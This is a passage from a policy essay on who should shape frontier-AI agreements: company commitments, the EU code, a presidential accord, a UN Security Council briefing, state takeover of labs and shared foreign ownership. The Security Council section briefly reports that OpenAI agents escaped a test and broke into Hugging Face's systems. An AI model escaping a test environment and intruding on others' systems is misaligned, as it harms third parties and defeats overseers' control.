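The ILO's history also shows that organised business can use a seat to block part of the enforcement of treaties. In 2012 the employers denied that a 1948 treaty on freedom of association protects the right to strike. They would not agree to a list of cases for the committee that examines whether governments keep their promises, so the committee examined no individual cases that year. The employers did not break any treaty by refusing, because they were not bound by one.

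### Promises in Seoul, rules in Brussels

AI companies have so far signed commitments alongside governments. The sixteen that did so in Seoul in May 2024 included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the big American developers. Each promised to say what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release the model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

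The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. By that March, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for the summit and did not publish a final version until August.

Twelve out of twenty is fairly good for a promise with no penalty, especially since the twelve included the leading American developers. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could make the others publish anything. Company signatures can also be fragile, as with Inflection AI, which signed in Seoul two months after Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of his staff.

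The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then consulted companies on how to comply with it. The Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from roughly a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than everyone else.

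OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the finished code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. Like any company that doesn't sign, it has to show that it complies without the simpler method available to signatories. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. So although the companies had real influence over the details, none could block the law by walking out. Their role was weaker than the seat Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but it is the most convincing example so far of companies helping to write rules for frontier AI.

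### The White House Accord

There is no such law behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

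1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

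Banks and other listed companies organise their financial audits in much the same way. But financial audits work partly because the law requires them and can punish an auditor who signs false accounts. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several people who attended without signing: Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft, the two big cloud providers, therefore did not join the accord. Su did not sign, perhaps because the accord is mainly about developers, although Huang, who also sells chips, did.

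The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and said that the measures might eventually become law. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. These plans leave the important details open. For example, a company could choose a friendly auditor and keep the findings private.

The accord is a limited model for company diplomacy because only American companies signed it. They did so in the presence of their own president, who did not promise any other government that they would comply. To make the accord an international commitment, he would need similar promises from Chinese companies and a way for each side to check the other's compliance.

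### Three companies at the Security Council

Six days earlier, executives had addressed other governments directly. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September, called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. Red Star News' *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) reported that major AI companies from both China and the United States had been invited. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* named DeepSeek and Moonshot but warned that the plans could still change. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quoted Chinese experts who welcomed Chinese firms' growing role in these discussions.

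The plans apparently did change. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a report on the session for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Amodei; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that a French official had given the same four names the day before. So three American companies briefed the Council. Xinhua would almost certainly have mentioned a Chinese company if one had spoken, so presumably none did.

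The executives did not ask for a vote at the briefing. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports.

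Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had gone further at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, arguing that the few companies leading the race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). It is a little odd to argue for company seats when executives keep asking governments to take charge, but an executive can ask for rules and still want a large say in what they contain.

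Delangue's speech made the best case for including companies in the discussions. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems after escaping from a test. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had too many restrictions. Diplomats discussing whether to restrict powerful models need this kind of information, and they probably would not have learned it from each other.

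Governments showed little eagerness to share their authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". Supporters of company seats start from the same premise, but Kratsios used it to argue against global regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted technology giants to submit to the law and to public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public cannot be left to technology companies. Russia's deputy ambassador came closest to ruling out company seats. Shang and Tan report that he said each state should decide on its own controls and that the international dialogue should be between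 governments.

The UN has been more willing to use people from companies as advisers. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, created a 39-member advisory body in 2023 that included technology executives, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*. The body had a one-year term and made recommendations to governments, which decided what to do with them.

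### An industry without one position

A seat for "the industry" would also require companies to agree on what they want. In July 2026 several industry leaders published competing plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares. The business interests in the right-hand column are easy to see, but the leaders may sincerely believe in plans that would benefit their companies.

| Who | What they proposed in July 2026 | Business interest |
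|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body, paid for by industry and overseen by the U.S. government, that would test models before release | Google already has the staff and money to pass demanding tests |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | More support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | People who run these models need chips |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese ones |
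| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide public access to very capable AI, to stop a few companies and governments controlling it | Meta wants its AI to reach as many people as possible |
| More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers | International tools for slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control | Many of them probably own shares that a slowdown would hurt |

The employees' petition was called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies may not be free to coordinate their pace on their own, because competition law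 restricts what rivals can agree to.

OpenAI has taken several positions. In May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported a worldwide AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it from the existing AI safety institutes. In July, OpenAI joined Meta, Microsoft and Google in signing Huang's letter for open models, although it mostly sells closed ones. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' petition. On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, the company again called on the United States to lead an effort on common safety standards, Báo Gia Lai's *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế* reports.

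These differences would matter in a negotiation over, for example, a ban on releasing the weights of very capable models. Such a ban would suit Anthropic fairly well. Huang and Zuckerberg would say it puts the technology in the hands of a few gatekeepers, and Hugging Face would lose much of its reason to exist. The companies could argue this out in front of the diplomats if each had its own seat. If they had to share one, the largest companies would probably settle on a position none of them objected to, and the result might look a lot like the White House Accord.

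Including Chinese developers would add another difficulty. Their leaders have rarely discussed whether AI could escape human control, according to The Straits Times, and have said little since the American debate grew louder in September. Chinese state media dismiss calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook". A DeepSeek delegate might privately disagree with Beijing, but American negotiators might not hear about it. They might well suspect that seats for Chinese companies only gave the Chinese government more votes.

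### Executives at the Trump-Xi summits

Some executives already have an informal role in negotiations. Huang and Apple's Tim Cook went with Trump to Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the U.S. trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed export controls on chips. Those controls were presumably the subject that interested Huang most.

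His presence did not get his products into China either. The US government had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. A seat in the American delegation gave him little influence over the Chinese government.

Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos had dinner with Trump and Xi at the White House on 24 September, after the leaders' talks. As with the earlier Beijing trip, it is hard to trace any result of the summit to the executives. Their meetings in Washington are probably more useful to them. In July, Axios reported that Altman had been showing the administration what OpenAI's next model could do, and had discussed tools for slowing AI down if the government ever wanted to.

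An informal seat also depends on one person and can disappear overnight. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Press reports included an allegation that he had been involved with a Chinese spy, but Beijing denied that the woman was a spy. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that U.S. officials said Trump did not plan to raise the matter, or Nvidia at all, with Xi. Whether or not the allegation is true, a president's guest has no fixed duties or obvious successor, whereas a formal adviser would normally have written instructions, rules on conflicts of interest and a deputy.

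### Who else would want a seat

The White House Accord requires very little, which lends some support to the worry about companies negotiating their own regulation. A company taking part in the negotiations could delay a clause for months, or supply the only figures on what the clause would cost.

Bayer would reply that companies have this influence anyway. Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* mentions that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Amazon and Altman are said to have given the same. At least other people can hear and answer what a company says in a formal session. But a seat would not stop the private lobbying. Without strict rules on disclosing meetings and payments, a company could take a reasonable position in public and ask for something else in private.

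Executives would not necessarily speak for their own staff. More than 1,200 employees published a petition of their own, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused the company of being locked in a race despite understanding the risks. Ordinary users and people outside the industry who may lose work to AI have even less access. The ILO gives workers a delegate, which none of the arrangements tried for AI has done.

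Countries without frontier AI developers have the most to lose from giving companies seats. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. If OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba had seats, the United States and China would each gain additional voices, and Kenya or Peru would gain none. Bayer thinks the extra weight of the leading powers realistically reflects who builds AI, and relies on equal representation of states to balance it. A small country might reasonably object that those powers already have enough influence.

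Most of the benefits of giving companies a seat at the negotiations do not depend on giving them a vote. Companies can give evidence, explain which tests are feasible and comment on drafts, as they did in Brussels and as chemical companies did when governments negotiated over the ozone layer. Bremmer and Suleyman would go further and ask companies to sign agreements. Their signatures could be useful where no law exists yet, as long as governments do not treat them as a reason to delay writing one.

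## The view that governments should take over development

Some people want governments to take over frontier AI, partly because a government that owned the leading AI laboratories would not need them to sign any agreement. A government could do this by buying the companies, merging them into a state project, or acquiring so many powers over them that formal ownership hardly matters.

### The case for a takeover

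If the country with the best model could break into its rivals' networks and design weapons faster than they can, its government would not want a company to decide who may use that model or which military tasks it may perform.

It could not rely on the company's security either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), cites a RAND scale with five levels of security. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which is roughly what is needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes a higher level. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check that claim, but someone has very likely tried.

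Public ownership could also make diplomacy easier. If the United States promised to stop training, a private developer could fight that promise, whereas the director of a state laboratory could be ordered to comply. A takeover would remove some of the practical vetoes over a treaty and make its parties better able to keep their promises, although the treaty would still need as many signatures.

Some supporters want a state project mainly to win a race with China, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants democratic control of the technology. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake.

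### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the U.S. government would end up "at the helm" and that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). According to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He left the project's legal form open, so it need not involve outright nationalisation.

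The idea soon reached Washington. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the essays with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Export controls had loosened.

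Events since then have given the forecast little support. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing, the White House Accord in September was also voluntary, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he expected the government to do very little before suddenly intervening on a large scale.

### From contracts to full ownership

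Governments have several options short of buying a laboratory. The least intrusive is to treat developers as defence contractors, giving them contracts for classified work and security clearances for the staff who do it. Developers still decide what else to build and can turn contracts down.

A government can also accumulate powers over a company that stays private. People often call this soft nationalisation. The government might demand reports on large training runs, post officials inside the laboratory, approve important customers or appoint directors. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. The government first monitors developers through reports and tests. It then requires permission for some training runs or releases. Finally, it brings the laboratories into its own operations, with secure facilities and priority when computing power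 is scarce. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis.

The United States is somewhere in the first stage. The June order rejects licensing but lets developers give the government access to a model before release through a voluntary 30-day process. According to the Cairo Review, several executives now believe the government expects early access even though the order makes it voluntary.

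Governments can also take shares in AI companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 federal deals involving stock or rights to buy it, some of them on untested legal authority. In the largest chip deal, the government bought 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Trump told TIME that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. But the Intel deal did not include a board seat, so a similar deal would give the government an interest in OpenAI's profits but hardly any control. A golden share, which lets a government veto particular decisions, would do more for safety and cost less.

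Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would carry out frontier training runs together at heavily guarded sites, and members would get access to the advanced chips. It would develop in five phases:

1. The governments and companies agree on a pilot project.
2. They run the pilot.
3. They increase investment gradually, using what they learned from it.
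4. They fold the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

Belfield thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to others than a project run by big technology companies or by one state. But China would not take part until the fifth phase. The partnership might have been pulling ahead for years by then, and China might reasonably doubt that there was much left to negotiate. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive, so that few outsiders could compete with the partnership.

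A government could instead fund its own developer and leave the private ones alone. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim Sung-jae, a professor of business administration, compares this approach with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The United States began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals during the First World War to make explosives. Henry Ford tried to buy the factories in 1921, but Congress turned him down and later made the site part of the Authority. A public AI developer would give officials their own experts, who could tell them whether a company was exaggerating the cost of a safety test, but it would not give them power over the company.

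Washington is currently moving in the opposite direction, toward greater reliance on private companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that the three companies are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and that the government was expected to add $100 million. The administration wants the owners of chips and data centres to pay most of the cost as it cuts public research budgets.

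The options would have quite different effects on who takes part in an agreement:

| Arrangement | Who would hold a seat | Who would drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and clearances | Governments as parties; companies as advisers or signatories of separate commitments | Nobody |
| Soft nationalisation | Governments as parties; developers mostly as advisers | Developers, from decisions on release that now need official permission; their shareholders stay |
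| Belfield's partnership | The United States and its allies, with partner companies in their delegations; China as a separate party | Independent developers in the member countries, after the fourth phase |
| Publicly funded developer | Governments, with their own experts; private companies as before | Nobody |
| Outright nationalisation | Governments, with laboratory directors as officials | Private developers and their shareholders |

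### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most direct test of whether the US government can command a private AI developer began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. According to Anthropic's account, reported in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA), the department insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

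Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

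Hegseth had also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. This law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of everyone else's. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on it. It is much less clear that the Act could make a company remove restrictions from a model, since the company could argue that the government was demanding a different product. Hegseth turned to procurement law instead. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Act implied that the military needed Claude, while the procurement threat implied that Claude was too risky to use.

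The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but may not tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

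The second law covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under this law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Limits that Anthropic trained into Claude could obstruct a military operation even if the company never touched the model again. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic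 as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion and Judge Lin's order against the wider ban both stand.

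The government has punished Anthropic without getting what it asked for. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it has kept both restrictions. It also raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called the company a supply chain risk on CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts the story, adds that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

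Supporters of a takeover can fairly say that a state laboratory would never have refused. But the order that failed required the developer to do something. In June, when the government told Anthropic to stop foreigners using two of its models, the company complied. A treaty on frontier AI would mostly require developers to stop doing things, and the government seems to be better at enforcing that kind of order. Getting honest test results would require more active help from developers, and a company could probably resist giving it for longer.

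The dispute also shows that a takeover would remove a developer's ability to refuse government requests. Anthropic's refusal may have been the only thing keeping Claude from being used for some kinds of surveillance. If the government owned the laboratory, the limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or the consciences of civil servants.

### Who would still hold a veto

The government would have to compensate the owners before it could take sole control of American AI. Press estimates of Anthropic's value after the listing range from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion, and OpenAI has been seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, Aschenbrenner calculated that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of U.S. output at their peaks,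 or about $100 billion a year today. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost more than 25 times that annual amount and would still leave Google's laboratory under Google's control.

A government that took over an AI company would also take on its financial commitments. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If Washington bought the company and then agreed with Beijing to pause training, it might owe cloud providers some $400 billion for computers it had promised not to use for training. It could still run existing models on them, but the pause would destroy much of the value of the company it had just bought. Public ownership would therefore transfer the financial interest in continued training from shareholders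 to the Treasury.

The U.S. government cannot nationalise TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands, so many suppliers would stay outside its control. Belfield points out that only one to three companies can do each of many steps in making AI chips. The foreign suppliers' governments would want something in return for cooperating. The need for their cooperation is a good argument for the partnership Belfield proposes over a purely American project, but it also brings several allies back into the negotiations.

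The government also could not own the staff. Some of the few hundred people who matter most might refuse to work on weapons, and others are foreigners who could not easily get a security clearance. According to the Cairo Review, even Beijing has reason to worry that a formal takeover could drive away the researchers who make its laboratories worth controlling.

A rival government might also assume, perhaps correctly, that the new state laboratory was a weapons programme. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so Beijing already has grounds to regard American developers as part of the state. A takeover would remove any doubt. It would also leave China with less public information about those developers, and China would want inspections to compensate.

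### What governments have done in wartime

Supporters can answer several of these objections with examples from history. A government can compensate owners without buying their companies. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the privately owned American railways, and the government ran them until March 1920. The owners kept their shares and received a rent based on their average earnings in the previous three years. A similar formula for AI companies would strongly favour the Treasury, because most of their value lies in growth that has not happened yet, and shareholders would fight it in court for the same reason.

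Governments have also dealt with executives who would not cooperate. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied federal orders on labour. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to seize the AI laboratories would have a much stronger legal case if Congress first passed a law authorising it.

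Staff are harder to compel. The Army sent drafted soldiers with scientific training to work at Los Alamos, but a conscript who disagrees with the project can be slow, careless or uninspired, and it may be months before anyone notices. Most wartime scientists came willingly because they feared a German bomb. A government that could persuade AI researchers of a comparable danger would probably keep most of them.

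Governments might still be able to negotiate limits on a state AI project that looked like a weapons programme. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their missiles by treaty even though both knew what the missiles were for. Openly military projects can be easier to negotiate over than commercial ones with a military use, provided each side can count what the other has. This would be harder with AI, because copies of a model are harder to count than missiles in silos.

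### Whether a takeover has to happen

Aschenbrenner treated government control as more or less inevitable once officials understood what AI could do. But governments have usually left the electricity, steel and computer industries in private hands, even though armies depend on them. They buy the ordinary product and guard the last few steps that turn it into a weapon. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because making the uranium or plutonium is the hard part and has to be guarded.

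The case for a government takeover of frontier AI depends on whether a model is dangerous by itself. If a model needs secret data and special software before it is useful to an army, the government can protect those and buy the rest. The case for a takeover is stronger if anyone who steals the model can immediately use it to attack a power grid, which would make it more like plutonium. Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, is some evidence for this second possibility, although its developer has restricted access without a takeover.

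Government control also faces political resistance. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control or public ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. His argument is a good reason not to treat such calls as forecasts, but it doesn't establish whether AI is an exception.

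The Cairo Review expects the United States to go no further than an arrangement like its defence industry, in which companies stay in private hands and the government has priority in an emergency. It lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, heavy military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough. Any of these would be a tense time for diplomacy. A president who seized the laboratories because China had pulled ahead would want them to catch up first, and might wait years before offering to limit them.

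## The view that foreign states and the public should hold shares

If the United States took over OpenAI and Anthropic, people in other countries would own no part of either. Bostrom would rather spread the ownership through a model he calls open global investment, in which companies keep developing AI and individuals, funds and governments anywhere in the world can buy their shares. The host government, probably the American one, regulates the companies and promises not to seize them.

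Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this. When he wrote in mid-2025, Alphabet, Meta and many of the main chip suppliers were publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, but he thought large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake in them. In a preface to a later version, he adds that he does not hold the idea with great conviction and wrote it down so that people could compare it with a Manhattan Project for AI and similar plans.

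### AGI Corp

Bostrom imagines an American company called AGI Corp. Ordinary savers, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy its shares. Rival governments may buy them too, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country.

All shares earn profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders. Bostrom also suggests that the US government could offer class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports.

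A shareholder's portion of the profits can be much larger than its portion of the votes. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI Corp has 99 class A shares for every class C share. The owners of class C then have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent, with 1 percent of the capital. A country that bought a fifth of the company, all in class A, would receive 20 percent of the profits and less than 2 percent of the votes. The United States might well offer China that deal, but China would have little reason to feel it had a say.

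The U.S. government could still ban an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models. The company could refuse to build something the government wanted, so a risky project would need the approval of both. In return for the investors' money, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Investors would want more than a promise, so AGI Corp would place some of its data centres abroad. If the US government seized the company, each host country could seize the data centre on its own territory. Bostrom also describes a technical version, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut AGI Corp down by withholding theirs.

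Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that. Data centres abroad are more realistic, since companies already build them wherever power is cheap. But a government that can seize a data centre may also be able to copy the model inside it, and the model would be worth far more than the building.

### Why a shareholder might race less

A state with no stake in AGI Corp can profit from AGI only by building its own, and it loses nothing by sabotaging the American project. If it owned a fifth of the company, an attack that cost the company $100 billion would cost the state $20 billion.

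Bostrom also expects that if politicians and business leaders in many countries owned shares in an AI company, they would have personal financial reasons to oppose its sabotage or seizure. He compares this to multinational companies that bring in prominent local families as co-investors before building something expensive in a country with weak courts. This is a plausible way to protect a company, but the same shareholders would presumably also oppose a treaty that cut its profits.

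He concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects a little smaller or less urgent. He can also imagine shares helping to persuade rivals to stop if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race risked human extinction, though fear would probably then influence them more than dividends. His main defence is that rivals would have even more reason to race against an American state project that offered them nothing.

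Companies with large stakes in other AI developers have still built their own AI. Google owns part of Anthropic while developing Gemini, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI when it set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025. Neither company even had to worry about being invaded, as a state might. Owning shares may have made them friendlier competitors, which is closer to what Bostrom claims.

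### The inequality comparison

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The calculation ranks the world's population from the smallest owner to the largest and plots a curve of the fraction of the total owned by everyone up to each point in the ranking. The coefficient is one minus twice the area under that curve.

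If a project belongs equally to everyone in the United States, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of the world's population, then rises in a straight line over the remaining 4.2 percent. The triangle under the curve has an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96.

No standard database gives a figure for how concentrated share ownership is worldwide. Bostrom starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares but about 35 percent of all wealth.

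So open investment looks less unequal than an American state project. But when a group of people own something equally, the coefficient is simply one minus their share of the world's population, and larger groups do better:

| Who owns the project | Share of world population | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States, equally | 4.2 percent | 0.96 |
| World shareholders, as Bostrom estimates | Not equal owners | 0.90–0.92 |
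| Everyone in the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan, equally | About 12 percent | 0.88 |
| Everyone in China, equally | About 17 percent | 0.83 |

On this measure, a Chinese state project would be fairer than open investment, and so would an equal partnership among rich democracies. Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion about China, because Chinese citizens would not really have equal control of a state project. Bostrom admits that equal control is an optimistic assumption in the American case too. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that public ownership is automatically more inclusive, but it doesn't show which arrangement is best.

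It also measures ownership, which is a poor guide to control. AGI Corp's class C shareholders could outvote everyone else, and only the host government could legally shut the company down. Even with one vote per share, most people wouldn't vote directly, because they own shares through funds that vote for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares these asset managers to elected representatives. But voters can remove a representative, while someone who dislikes how a fund votes can only move their savings, and few people know how their fund votes.

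The poorer half of the world's people hold about 2 percent of all wealth and almost no shares, so they would gain almost nothing directly. The lower coefficient therefore mostly reflects gains to well-off people outside the United States. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that taxes on profits would pay for public services. The largest part of the tax would normally go to the country where the company is based.

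### What Intelsat's members received

The closest precedent for shared ownership between countries is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its early years in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

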